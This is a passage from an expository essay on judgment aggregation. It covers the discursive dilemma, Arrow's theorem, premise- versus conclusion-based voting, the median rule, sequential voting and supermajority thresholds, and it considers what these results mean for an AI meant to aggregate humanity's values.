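The subjunctive reading seems closer to what people dispute when they disagree about a moral principle, so the dictatorship theorem applies less securely to values than its usual presentation suggests. This makes little practical difference, though, because among rules that treat everyone alike and set a threshold of support for each of the four propositions, only the rule that requires unanimity for each is always consistent.

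Some agendas are path-connected but not pair-negatable. An example is P, Q and "P and Q are either both true or both false". On this agenda, a group can stay consistent by accepting a proposition exactly when an odd number of its members do. Each extra supporter then reverses the result. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from the impossibility result "narrow and unattractive".

Dropping unanimity preservation doesn't help much either. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, showed that on agendas with an especially rich logical structure, a rule that meets the other conditions either is dictatorial or always returns the same judgments. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extended Dokow and Holzman's analysis to rules that need not respect unanimous views, and formalized the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

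### Preference cycles and Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem about voting. It concerns rankings, but a ranking is a set of judgments, each about which of two options is better. Suppose three people rank a tax on meat, a ban on cages and a ban on all factory farming. Person 1 ranks them in that order. Person 2 puts the full ban first, then the tax, then the cage ban. Person 3 puts the cage ban first, then the full ban, then the tax.

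| | Tax better than cage ban? | Cage ban better than full ban? | Tax better than full ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries are the same as in the farming table. The majority prefers the tax to the cage ban, the cage ban to the full ban, and the full ban to the tax, which is a Condorcet cycle.

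Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. He required the group to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options using only how people rank those two. When rankings are restated as judgments on propositions, these requirements become unanimity preservation and independence. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both.

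Dokow and Holzman derive this result, for rankings without ties, by checking their two agenda conditions. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, but consistent ranking excludes yes–yes–no and no–no–yes, which leaves six. Unlike in the original farming agenda, rejecting one claim here can force a person to accept another. For example, someone who denies that the tax is better than the cage ban, but thinks the tax is better than the full ban, must think the cage ban is better than the full ban. Steps like this make the agenda path-connected. A path-connected agenda can lack pair-negatability only if its number of consistent sets of answers is a power of two. Three options have six rankings, four have 24, and the number is never a power of two for more options, so the agenda is also pair-negatable.

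Arrow's original theorem also allows people to be indifferent between options, and Dokow and Holzman cover that case in a follow-up paper by allowing abstentions. Robert Wilson proposed the common framework in 1975 to extend Arrow's theorem beyond preferences, long before judgment aggregation had a name. A designer who asked people to rank policies, rather than judge the reasons for them, would therefore face the same kind of impossibility.

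### Pluralism, majorities and rationality

In 2011, List restated the conflict as a trilemma for democracy. Pluralism requires a procedure to work for any combination of consistent individual views. Under a basic form of majoritarianism, the group may not accept a proposition that a majority rejects. Collective rationality requires the group's judgments to be complete and consistent. No procedure meets all three requirements on an agenda with a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

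In the farming table, majorities reject not-P, not-Q and C, so completeness would commit the group to the contradictory majority view. This trilemma assumes much more about the rule than Arrow's theorem does, since it requires the group to defer to majorities, but it makes the choices easy to see because any two of the demands are compatible.

Keeping both majority rule and rationality requires restricting which views people may hold. Unidimensional alignment is one such restriction. Endriss describes a more general one, due to Dietrich and List, which ensures that majority judgments are consistent by requiring every minimal inconsistent set with more than one member to contain two propositions that nobody accepts together. In the farming case, neither restriction holds if the group contains all three kinds of people in the table.

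Giving up rationality instead could mean leaving some questions open. But Endriss reports that if a group drops only completeness and keeps the other conditions of the dictatorship theorem, an oligarchy replaces the dictator, and the group accepts whatever all members of a fixed set of people accept.

An AI that served humanity would have to work with whatever views people hold, unless idealizing those views brought them into sufficient agreement, and it could not act sensibly on contradictory aims. Majoritarianism is therefore the hardest requirement to keep. An AI that gave it up would sometimes have to accept a proposition that most people reject, and someone would have to decide which one.

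### Should each proposition stand alone?

Critics attack independence more than any other condition, and its defenders value it mainly as protection against manipulation. If a rule violates independence, there are two situations in which each person's view of some proposition is the same, but the group's judgment on it differs because people's views on other matters differ. If an agenda-setter removes those other matters and asks about the proposition alone, the group must give the same answer in both situations, so in one of them the shorter agenda reverses its judgment. Dietrich (2006) uses this argument to show that any rule without independence lets an agenda-setter change the group's judgment in some situation.

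Independence also matters for dishonest voting. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a person who disagrees with the group about some proposition can change the group's judgment to her own by misreporting her views. They prove that a rule cannot be manipulated exactly when it is independent and extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject that proposition. Under a premise-based procedure, the ban in the farming table passes. Person 3 opposes the ban but believes Q, that the state has the power to impose it. If she votes against Q anyway, Q loses by two to one and the ban fails. The theorem concerns only whether she has this opportunity. Whether she would take it depends on whether she cares more about the outcome or about the group's reasons.

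Dishonest voting may be less of a problem for a process like Yudkowsky's, which would work out what people want instead of counting their ballots. Agenda-setters are still a danger, because somebody has to decide which questions the process will settle.

But independence protects a group from agenda-setters only in part. Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank where most board members do not expect prices to rise. The chair wants the opposite verdict, so he replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. A different majority answers yes to each, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise. Majority voting satisfies independence, which prevents an agenda-setter from reversing an answer while the question stays on the ballot. He can still replace the question with others that lead to a different answer. To prevent that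 too, a rule would have to satisfy independence for every proposition that can be built from those on the agenda. Once an agenda has more than one question, only dictatorships and rules with a fixed result meet that standard.

The main objection to independence is that it ignores reasons. Dietrich made this point in the same 2006 paper that defended the condition. Under independence, only people's views on the ban itself may count, so a group cannot accept the ban *because* it accepts P, Q and the doctrine.

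In *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (2015), Dietrich traces the fault to an assumption that each proposition is relevant only to itself. One of his examples is about grading politicians. Suppose three people grade a politician bad, good and excellent, and the group adopts the middle grade, good. If the first person changes his grade from bad to excellent, the middle grade becomes excellent, so the group no longer grades her as good. In both cases only the second person chose "good", so the rule violates independence, yet it does not seem unreasonable.

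Several researchers have looked for a weaker condition that keeps what is sensible in independence. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, require only that a group can decide unrelated parts of an agenda separately. Views on income tax then could not affect the verdict on factory farming, but views on P and Q could. Dietrich (2015) proposes specifying which propositions are relevant to which, and letting the group's judgment on each depend only on those relevant to it. This allows rules that settle propositions in an order of priority, with earlier decisions constraining later ones.

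Weakening the conditions does not always remove the impossibility. Dietrich proves four new impossibility theorems for his version, and Mongin proved one that requires independence only for the simplest propositions, those without logical connectives. Endriss also cites a 2013 result by Ilan Nehama showing that requiring independence and consistency only approximately helps little.

For linked propositions, the critics have the stronger case. In the farming table, two people form the majority against the ban, but a majority rejects each one's reason for opposing it. A rule that satisfies independence must ignore this, though it is plainly relevant. But a rule that uses this information must specify which propositions are reasons for which, and people disagree about that too. One person opposes the ban because she thinks animal suffering does not count, while another finds the ban so absurd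 that he concludes animal suffering cannot count. If designers decided which propositions count as reasons, they would have much the same power over the outcome that independence was meant to deny to agenda-setters.

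## Should a group vote on the premises or on the conclusion?

Neither procedure is better in every case. Voting on the premises gives a group consistent reasons for its decision, but it can commit the group to a decision that every member opposes, and the outcome can depend on how the question is divided into premises. Voting on the conclusion alone avoids both problems, but it leaves the group without agreed reasons, and the group can still contradict itself when a related question comes up.

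The premise-based procedure takes majority votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. In the farming example, the group using it bans factory farming. The conclusion-based procedure puts only C to a vote, and the group then doesn't ban factory farming. It also takes no position on whether animal suffering counts or what the state may forbid.

Premise voting avoids the impossibility theorems by violating independence, because the group's judgment on C depends on what people think of P and Q. Conclusion voting satisfies independence and avoids the theorems by removing the reasons from the agenda, since a majority vote on a single question cannot produce a contradiction.

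When a conclusion requires every premise, a group that would accept it in a direct vote would also accept it by voting on the premises. If more than half of the group accepts C, those same people accept every premise, so every premise has a majority too. But the farming table shows that a ban can pass a vote on the premises and still fail a direct vote. When a single premise is enough, as with the employees' time clock, premise voting is the stricter procedure. A judge sitting alone would get the same answer either way. For panels, Mongin (2018) reports that the legal literature has found no clear-cut solution.

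### Why a group might owe consistent reasons

Pettit defends premise voting with a republican theory of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A state has to interfere, since it taxes and punishes people, so its citizens must be able to challenge its decisions. To do that, they need to know the state's reasons, and the state must respond if those reasons are false or do not support the decision.

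He calls an agent "conversable" if others can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them later. A group that votes on premises is conversable. If a group votes only on conclusions, there is little point in asking for its reasons, because the majority view of the reasons may support the opposite decision.

Pettit imagines himself as three selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo, to show how odd this would look in one person. His economical self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological self opposes buying a car but thinks a Volvo is the best one available. His social self wants to keep up with the neighbours, so it favours both having a car and choosing a Volvo. If the selves voted on the purchase itself, he would not buy the Volvo, yet he would tell anyone who asked that he should have a car and that a Volvo was the best choice. Pettit's ideal is a community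 that decides as coherently as one person. Kornhauser and Sager associate this ideal with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called it "integrity".

The analogy has a weak point, because the three selves are not people with claims of their own, so overruling the ecological self does not wrong it. But Persons 2 and 3 can fairly complain if the group bans something that most of its members want to permit.

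A stronger argument is Pettit's point that groups build up a record of decisions over time, even if they don't care whether their members share reasons. A political party that has promised to cut taxes and to spend more in some areas has limited what it can consistently decide about the rest of its budget. It can't vote on each question separately and expect its policies to fit together. When a new vote conflicts with the record, the party must either let its earlier judgments settle the matter or withdraw one of them.

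Pettit thinks it is usually not enough for members to answer for their reasons individually, as judges do when they write separate opinions. A group outlasts its members, and it may have too many of them for anyone to question. He also objects that the result of a conclusion vote depends partly on how far the majorities for the premises overlap, which is not itself a reason for or against the decision. This second objection is less convincing. In the farming example, the overlap is the number of people who accept the whole case for a ban, and a defender of conclusion voting would say that this is the number that should count.

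Voting on the premises also has practical benefits. When members vote only on the conclusion, they can more easily hide a prejudice, and anyone who has already rejected one premise has no need to think about the others.

Pettit concedes that a whole electorate will rarely agree on which considerations are relevant, and that the most anyone can ask of so large a group may be that each person reasons well. An AI that served all of humanity would face this difficulty in an extreme form. Perfect knowledge of everyone's views would not remove it, because people would still disagree about the doctrine. But such an AI would also act over a long time on many connected questions, and Pettit's argument for consistent reasons is strongest under those conditions.

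### Agreement without shared reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing why. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) gives the example of a legislature that wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members value its beauty, others the tourists it attracts, and others its religious significance. If the legislature declared that it was protecting God's creation, it would alienate atheists who support the policy. Likewise, people who believe in human rights disagree about where those rights come from, and it is unclear what a state would gain by taking a side.

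List calls the general position behind such examples the minimal liberal account. On this account, a group should usually decide only on actions and policies and leave the reasons to its members. List describes the resulting decisions as "incompletely theorized", a phrase from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Defenders think that once people agree on a policy, a vote on fundamental reasons is unnecessary and causes conflict that might break the agreement.

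In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen (2024) finds a similar concern in the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that demanding agreement on reasons would exclude citizens otherwise willing to cooperate. Moen nonetheless wants groups such as legislatures and courts to settle on collective reasons. A member who wants the group to adopt her reason has to offer one that others could accept, so she has to learn what they think and explain what she knows. Individuals may keep their private reasons and need common ones only when they act as a group.

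This is a good argument for discussing reasons, but a weaker one for letting votes on them decide the outcome. A committee could debate every premise and still vote only on the conclusion. Moen answers that people will take more care over reasons if the group must adopt some of them. That is plausible for a committee whose members meet, but much less so for billions of people who will never have to persuade one another.

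### When premise voting overrules everyone

When a conclusion requires two premises, a group that votes on the premises can never adopt a conclusion that all its members reject, because the majorities for P and Q must have at least one person in common, and that person accepts C. With three premises, there may be no one who belongs to all three majorities. Suppose the farming question also depends on R, the proposition that a ban would reduce suffering instead of moving it abroad. Person 1, who accepted the ban before, doubts R, while persons 2 and 3 believe it.

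| | P | Q | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A two-to-one majority accepts each premise, so the group bans factory farming even though all three people oppose a ban. This is hard to describe as following their values.

The same thing can happen when a single reason would be enough. In Moen's example, three Belgian regions consider whether to join a common currency. One supports it because it would lower transaction costs, another because it would improve control of inflation, and the third because it would lower interest rates. Each region rejects the other two reasons, so each reason loses by two to one, and premise voting would keep Belgium out of a currency that all three regions want.

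However, a group should not always adopt a conclusion just because it is unanimous. List describes three judges deciding whether to imprison a defendant who may have committed any of three crimes. Each judge believes he committed a different one, so all three would imprison him, but a majority rejects each charge. The votes follow the same pattern as in the Belgian example, but here the premise-based result, acquittal, seems right. A court needs a legal ground for imprisoning someone, and punishing an innocent man would be a more serious mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

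The answer changes again if the question is whether the defendant should have a new trial. If each judge finds a different procedural flaw, and any one flaw would justify a retrial, List would follow the unanimous conclusion, because wrongly denying a retrial would be the worse error. People's judgments are the same in all these cases, so they cannot alone determine which procedure is right. The choice also depends on which mistake is worse and on whether the group owes anyone a public justification.

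On factory farming, people disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who most fears letting animals suffer has a reason to choose premise voting, which makes the ban easier to pass, while someone who most fears needless coercion has a reason to choose conclusion voting. A designer who picked a procedure for either reason would already have taken a side in the dispute the vote was meant to settle.

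Pettit discusses a retrial case of his own in which most of the judges want a new trial, but no single ground for one wins a majority. He admits that refusing a retrial would be implausible, and he thinks a group committed to collective reasons can still grant one. The judges could revise one of their votes on the grounds, treat "there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single premise, or agree to dismiss a ground only if everyone rejects it. Any of these would keep the group's reasons consistent. But in each case the judges would look at the conclusion first and then adjust how they count the premises, which gives up much of what distinguished premise voting from conclusion voting.

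### How somebody divides the question

The result of premise voting also depends on how the premises are worded. We can replace Q in the original example with E, the proposition that P and Q are either both true or both false. P and E are both true exactly when P and Q are both true, so C still depends on the same facts. The three people's opinions stay the same.

| | P | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
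| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

P still wins, but E loses by two to one, so the group now rejects the ban. It must also conclude that Q is false, since P is true and the two differ. Yet two of the three people accept Q, and the group accepted it when it voted on Q directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, researchers study this as a problem of decision framing, in which logically equivalent agendas can lead to different decisions.

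A defender of premise voting can reply that E is artificial. Nobody supports a ban on factory farming because two other propositions have the same truth value, so a group that votes on people's actual reasons would never ask about E. That answers this example, but sensible people can also divide a question in different ways. In the example with three premises, a drafter could combine Q and R and ask whether the state could ban factory farming both legitimately and effectively. Only person 3 accepts the combined premise, so it loses two to one and the ban fails, although the ban passed when the group voted on Q and R separately.

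Neither version looks manipulative. Combining premises can make the conclusion harder to reach but never easier, because anyone who accepts the combination also accepts each part. If a drafter combines all the premises, the single premise that remains is equivalent to C, so voting on it gives the same result as conclusion voting. The drafter therefore decides how close premise voting is to conclusion voting by choosing which premises to combine.

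### Dishonest votes

People may not answer honestly. Under premise voting, person 2 can block the ban by falsely rejecting P, and person 3 can do the same by falsely rejecting Q. Neither would gain by lying under conclusion voting, since both already vote against C.

List draws on work with Franz Dietrich that distinguishes two kinds of voter. Outcome-oriented voters care most about the group reaching the conclusion they believe in, while reason-oriented voters care most about the group adopting their views on the premises. An outcome-oriented voter does best to vote for every premise if she accepts the conclusion and against every premise if she rejects it. When everyone votes this way, each premise gets as many votes as the conclusion would, so voting on the premises leads to the same decision as voting on the conclusion.

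In the farming example, P and Q would then each lose by two to one. The majority would get the outcome it wanted, but the group would officially hold that animal suffering does not count, which most of its members do not believe. Premise voting would lose its main advantage, because the group's stated reasons would misrepresent what its members think. Later decisions based on those reasons would repeat the error.

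Reason-oriented voters have no motive to lie about premises. List speculates that public discussion might encourage this attitude, and suggests that people who argue face to face are more likely to be caught misrepresenting their views. Moen finds it more plausible that people care most about outcomes, but worries less about strategic voting, because it gives people an incentive to learn what others think and gives nobody an unfair advantage if everyone can easily see how to do it. That might be true of three regions deciding on a currency, but in a very large population, organised groups would know far more than ordinary voters about which premises were close to losing.

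Conclusion voting is safe from manipulation only when the group decides a single question. Moen considers a version in which the group also adopts whatever majority views on the reasons are consistent with its verdict. A Belgian region that favours joining the currency might then vote against it, because it cares most that Belgium reject the reasons it disagrees with. List reports that when a group must judge the doctrine as well as the premises and the conclusion, every procedure that treats people equally, respects unanimous judgments and always gives a complete and consistent answer can be manipulated in some situation.

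### What a bare verdict leaves out

In the farming example, a group that votes on the conclusion decides not to ban factory farming without deciding why. Moen sees the same gap in the US Supreme Court, where the nine justices vote on the outcome and one member of the majority then writes the justification. The others in the majority may have had different reasons for their votes, so the reasons in the opinion could be those of a single justice. Other justices can publish their own opinions, which makes the disagreement visible but does not give the court a shared reason.

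The gap matters most when a new question arises. Suppose the legislature that protected the habitat must decide whether to build a road into it. Members who wanted to attract tourists will favour the road, and members who wanted to preserve rare species will oppose it. The decision to protect the habitat offers no guidance, because the legislature deliberately avoided saying what the protection was for. Training an AI only on people's verdicts about particular answers resembles conclusion voting, and the AI would have similar difficulty with questions unlike those in its training.

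Holding a separate conclusion vote each time brings the original problem back. Suppose the three people in the farming example next consider two laws. One would require laboratories to give animals pain relief, and all three agree that the state should pass it exactly when P is true. The other would let courts confiscate profits made from suffering that counts morally, and all three agree that the state should pass it exactly when Q is true. Persons 1 and 2 vote for the first law, and persons 1 and 3 vote for the second, so both pass.

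The group has now voted only on practical conclusions, yet its decisions conflict. Given what everyone agrees, the first law is right only if P is true and the second only if Q is true, and if both are true, the group should have banned factory farming. List's defence of conclusion voting covers an agenda with one question or with several unconnected ones. It therefore applies to a committee that meets once to award a prize, but not to a government or an AI that goes on acting for many people.

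Premise voting would easily handle the two new laws, because the group would already have accepted P and Q. Its decisions would be consistent, but it would have to adopt a ban that most people oppose and overrule the majority again whenever the same premises implied another unpopular conclusion.

### Which procedure finds the truth?

If the questions have correct answers, a group can also ask which procedure is more likely to produce them. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of being right about each premise, whether it is true or false, and that their errors are independent, both between people and between premises. All three are right about a given premise with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right about that premise 64.8% of the time.

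If both premises are true, premise voting gives the right conclusion only when both majorities are right, which has a probability of 0.648², or about 42%. Under conclusion voting, each person has a 36% chance of being right about both premises and so accepting C, and a majority of the three does so about 30% of the time. If both premises are false, premise voting fails only when both majorities are wrong, so it succeeds 88% of the time. Under conclusion voting, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly accepting both premises and so accepting C, and the majority correctly rejects C 93% of the time.

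| | One person alone | Premise voting, three people | Conclusion voting, three people | Premise voting, very large group | Conclusion voting, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 36% | 42% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| One true, one false | 76% | 77% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Both false | 84% | 88% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average, if each premise is as likely true as false | 68% | 71% | 73% | 100% | 75% |

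On average, conclusion voting does slightly better in a group of three, because mistakes about the premises often don't affect the conclusion. If P is true and Q is false, someone who gets both wrong still correctly rejects C. With 60% reliability, conclusion voting does better in groups of up to nine, and premise voting starts to do better at eleven.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge independently and are more likely to be right than wrong about each premise, the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right about each one. Voting on the premises is therefore almost certain to give the right conclusion. Voting on the conclusion is also almost certain to be right if either premise is false, but if both are true, it almost always fails unless each person has more than about a 71% chance of judging each premise correctly.

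Pettit and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz did a similar calculation for three people with two-thirds reliability and found that the group was right 77% of the time under premise voting and 81% under conclusion voting. The 81% figure is slightly too high, because they averaged each person's chance of success over the possible cases before working out the majority's. Taking the cases separately gives 78%, which still leaves conclusion voting narrowly ahead.

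The ranking changes in favor of premise voting if the group must be right for the right reasons. If P is true and Q is false, a person who rejects C because she denies P is right by luck. When each person is 60% reliable on each premise, the majority votes on the premises are both right 42% of the time, but most of the members are right about both premises only 30% of the time. When Pettit and Rabinowicz raised each person's reliability to eight-ninths, premise voting still led on this measure, by 93% to 89%. Pettit thinks this is the measure that matters, because the point of deliberation is to understand a question, not just to reach the right answer by luck.

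Luc Bovens and Rabinowicz developed the comparison in a 2006 article, *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*. Moen cites it as support for premise voting when a group wants to be right for the right reasons. According to List, they also argued that conclusion voting is sometimes better at reaching the correct answer regardless of the reasons. List objects to their measure, which combines all the cases into a single probability of being right. A medical test that always came back negative would be useless, but it would score very well on that measure if the disease were rare.

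The last column of the table supports his objection. Under conclusion voting, a very large group with 60% reliability always rejects C, whatever the facts. It is right 75% of the time only because C is false in three of the four equally likely cases. The single figure is more informative for a small committee, because the committee's verdict varies with the facts. If its members care only about how often they are right, and wrongly rejecting C is no worse than wrongly accepting it, the figure gives them a modest reason to vote on the conclusion.

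Premise voting loses its advantage if people are better at judging the conclusion than at judging the premises. List imagines experts deciding whether a space shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. They may be good at sensing that something is wrong but bad at finding the faulty part. Suppose one of three components is faulty, and each expert has a 30% chance of blaming the right one and a 15% chance of blaming each of the others. In a large group, about 60% of the experts say the shuttle is unsafe, so conclusion voting stops the launch, but premise voting approves it because at least 70% believe any given component works.

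His advice is to vote on whichever propositions people are more likely to get right than wrong. This is easier to do for shuttle components than for values. Many people may sense that a practice is wrong but disagree about which principle it violates, and in that case they resemble the experts. In other cases, most people may find a familiar practice acceptable only because they have never considered what their principles imply. Large numbers help only if errors are mostly independent, and moral errors often are not, because people who grow up in the same culture tend to share them. If most people were wrong about P for that reason, a vote on P would be more likely to give the wrong answer in a larger group.

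All of this assumes that the propositions are true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts such comparisons to questions on which there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a defendant committed a murder. P and Q both look like moral claims. If moral claims only express attitudes, nobody can be 60% reliable about them, and the jury theorem gives no reason to prefer either procedure. The arguments about consistent reasons, unanimous opposition and the power of whoever writes the questions would still apply, because they don't depend on there being a moral truth.

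## What other procedures keep collective judgments consistent, and what do they cost?

A group can keep its judgments consistent by choosing all of them together, by letting earlier decisions settle later ones, or by accepting only propositions with very broad support. The first two methods violate independence. Requiring broad support preserves it but leaves questions undecided, possibly nearly all of them in a population of billions.

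### Choosing the nearest consistent position

Under a distance-based rule, the group adopts the consistent position that has the fewest disagreements with its members' views, added up across all members. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, credit the proposal to a 2006 article by Gabriella Pigozzi, who adapted it from work in computer science on merging sets of beliefs. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, call it the median rule and note that Miller and Osherson had named it "Prototype" in 2009. When people vote on rankings, the median rule is the same as a rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

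The farming agenda allows four consistent positions:

| Position the group could adopt | Disagreements with person 1 | With person 2 | With person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and the ban | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Q only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| None of the three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule excludes rejecting everything but leaves the three people's positions tied. Suppose four more people join, two with person 1's view, one with person 2's and one with person 3's. The totals become 8, 10, 10 and 13, so the group accepts both premises and bans factory farming, although four of the seven oppose the ban.

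This result occurs because P and Q each win by five to two, while the ban loses by only four to three. The group has to overrule one of these majorities to be consistent, and in the farming case the median rule always overrules the narrowest. If one of person 1's allies had sided with person 2 instead, the narrowest majority would have been the one for Q, so the group would have rejected Q and allowed factory farming to continue. When the majority judgments are already consistent, the rule adopts them.

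Nehring and Pivato prove that, under some technical assumptions, only the median rule meets three requirements. First, the group must not adopt a position if another agrees with more majorities, taking the size of those majorities into account. Second, if two parts of a population would each choose the same position, the whole population must choose it too. Third, tiny changes in the distribution of opinion must not cause arbitrary jumps in the result. They call the number of disagreements between a person and the group that person's "burden of compromise", and the median rule minimizes the total burden.

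To see how the rule violates independence, suppose the two people who accept only Q change their minds and accept neither premise. Nobody's opinion of the ban has changed, and it still loses four to three. But Q now also loses four to three, so the majority judgments are consistent and the group no longer adopts the ban. This seems reasonable because the case for the ban has lost support, but a rule that used only the votes on C could not have responded to that loss.

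The result also depends on what else is on the agenda, which is a drawback. The three original people could also vote on the two laws from the previous section. Everyone agrees that one law is right exactly when P is true and the other exactly when Q is, so each disagreement about a premise now counts twice, once for the premise and once for the law that depends on it. Person 1's position has a total of 6 disagreements, persons 2 and 3's positions have 7 each, and rejecting everything has 9. This breaks the tie and the ban passes, although nobody has changed an opinion or revealed a new one.

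With enough additions like these, the rule can even produce a result that everyone opposes. In the earlier example with a third premise, R, premise voting leads to a ban that all three people oppose. The median rule at first rejects the ban, because adopting it would create 6 disagreements, while adopting any one person's view would create only 4. But suppose the agenda also includes three laws for each premise, and everyone agrees that each law is right exactly when its premise is true. Each premise then counts four times. Adopting one person's view now creates 16 disagreements and adopting the ban creates 15, so the median rule also bans factory farming, even though all three people oppose the ban.

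A designer could correct for this by giving less weight to propositions that repeat one another. Nehring and Pivato allow for weights, and think it would be quite arbitrary to count premises and conclusions equally. But the weights largely determine the result. If the premises weigh much more than the conclusion, the median rule gives the same answer as premise voting. If the conclusion weighs much more, the group keeps the majority's verdict on the ban and changes its view of a premise to fit. Someone must still decide how much a reason should count against a verdict, because that can't be worked out from the votes.

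The median rule can also be hard to compute. Premise voting requires little more than counting, while the median rule requires a search among consistent positions, and 100 unrelated premises allow about 10³⁰ of them. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, the search is unnecessary if the majority judgments are already consistent. But no shortcut is known that works in general, because finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. Even 20 options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings.

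A much easier approximation is for the group to adopt the complete views of whichever member has the fewest total disagreements with everyone else. The result is always consistent because each member's views are, and it has at most twice the smallest possible number of disagreements with the members. (Two members cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from the best position, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.) The chosen member is not a dictator, since someone else would be chosen if opinions were distributed differently. But twice the minimum is a loose guarantee, and the group can never adopt a compromise that no member already holds.

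### Deciding in order

Real groups seldom settle all their questions at once. A government sets taxes in one month and spending in another, and a court is bound by its earlier rulings. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies a procedure in which a group takes propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions already imply an answer, the group adopts that answer, and otherwise it votes. It can never contradict itself, because it never accepts anything that conflicts with what it has already accepted.

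In the farming example, the group can vote on any two of the three propositions and infer its judgment on the last:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, C | Accept P, 2–1 | Accept Q, 2–1 | Accept the ban |
| P, C, Q | Accept P, 2–1 | Reject the ban, 2–1 | Reject Q |
| Q, C, P | Accept Q, 2–1 | Reject the ban, 2–1 | Reject P |

Each order leads the group to adopt a different person's complete position, and the group always overrules its majority on whichever proposition comes last. The first order is the premise-based procedure. Under the third order, the group concludes that animal suffering does not count because it has already decided not to ban factory farming. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a similar example about a government that must decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to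 take action against it. If the government first votes to act, and then votes that action is right exactly when the country has such weapons, it must infer that the weapons exist, even though most of its members believe they don't.

An order is easier to defend if it reflects which propositions support which, so that facts and principles come before policies, as in premise voting. A chronological order can be defended on other grounds, since a government that goes back on its commitments may lose credibility and a court must respect precedent. But either kind of order can produce bad results. In one of List's examples, all three members of a government oppose a tax rise, and all agree that without one they can increase spending on at most two of education, health and defence. A different pair of members supports each increase. If the government votes on the tax first, it rejects the rise,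 approves the first two spending increases and has to refuse the third. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and must then raise taxes, which every member opposes.

This gives power to whoever sets the order. In the farming example, a person who wanted the ban would try to have C decided last, and an opponent would try to have it decided earlier. The procedure also rewards dishonest voting. Suppose the government votes on taxes first, then education, health and defence, and the third member cares most about defence. She also supports more health spending, but she can vote against it so that it fails and leaves room to increase defence spending.

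List proves that changing the order in which a group votes on propositions can reverse a judgment exactly when the group's separate majority votes would be inconsistent. The order then determines which majority judgment is overruled. He also shows that no rule can make the order irrelevant in every case if it treats people alike, uses the same standard for every proposition and always gives a complete answer.

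Individuals can face the same problem. List imagines someone who is initially inclined to accept that young people should be free to choose their own plans after school, and that this freedom makes compulsory national service unjustifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime and that, if it does, it is justifiable. He will conclude that national service is unjustifiable if he starts with freedom and justifiable if he starts with crime, and his reasoning is valid either way. A person can reconsider which inclination to give up, but a group whose members are each consistent has no individual error to correct. If an AI decided questions as they arose, whichever happened to come first could fix its position on many later ones.

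### Requiring more than a majority

A group can instead accept a proposition only if its support exceeds some high threshold, and take no position when neither the proposition nor its negation has enough support. If the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda contains *k* propositions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group guarantees consistency.

To prove this, suppose the group accepted an inconsistent set of propositions. That set would contain a minimal inconsistent subset with *j* members, where *j* is at most *k*. Since each of these *j* propositions has support above (*k* − 1)/*k*, fewer than 1/*k* of the people reject it. The people who reject at least one of them therefore make up less than *j*/*k* of the group, and *j*/*k* is at most 1. So at least one person accepts all *j* propositions, which is impossible because each person is consistent.

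| Members of the largest minimal inconsistent set | Support required | Minority that can block a proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | More than 90% | 10% |
| 100 | More than 99% | 1% |

Support must exceed the threshold, not just reach it, because ten propositions that cannot all be true together can each have exactly 90% support, as in the earlier example.

In List's version of this result, *k* was the number of distinct propositions on the agenda, not counting negations. Dietrich and List replaced this cruder measure with the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. For 100 unrelated issues, each with two premises and a conclusion like the farming example, List's measure gives a threshold of 99.67%. Support above two-thirds is enough, because no contradiction on this agenda needs more than three propositions. An AI could therefore answer many questions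 without near-unanimity if they formed small, separate clusters. Human values probably don't divide so neatly. An argument about farming leads to others about food prices, rural jobs and the limits of state power, and each additional premise that a conclusion depends on raises the threshold.

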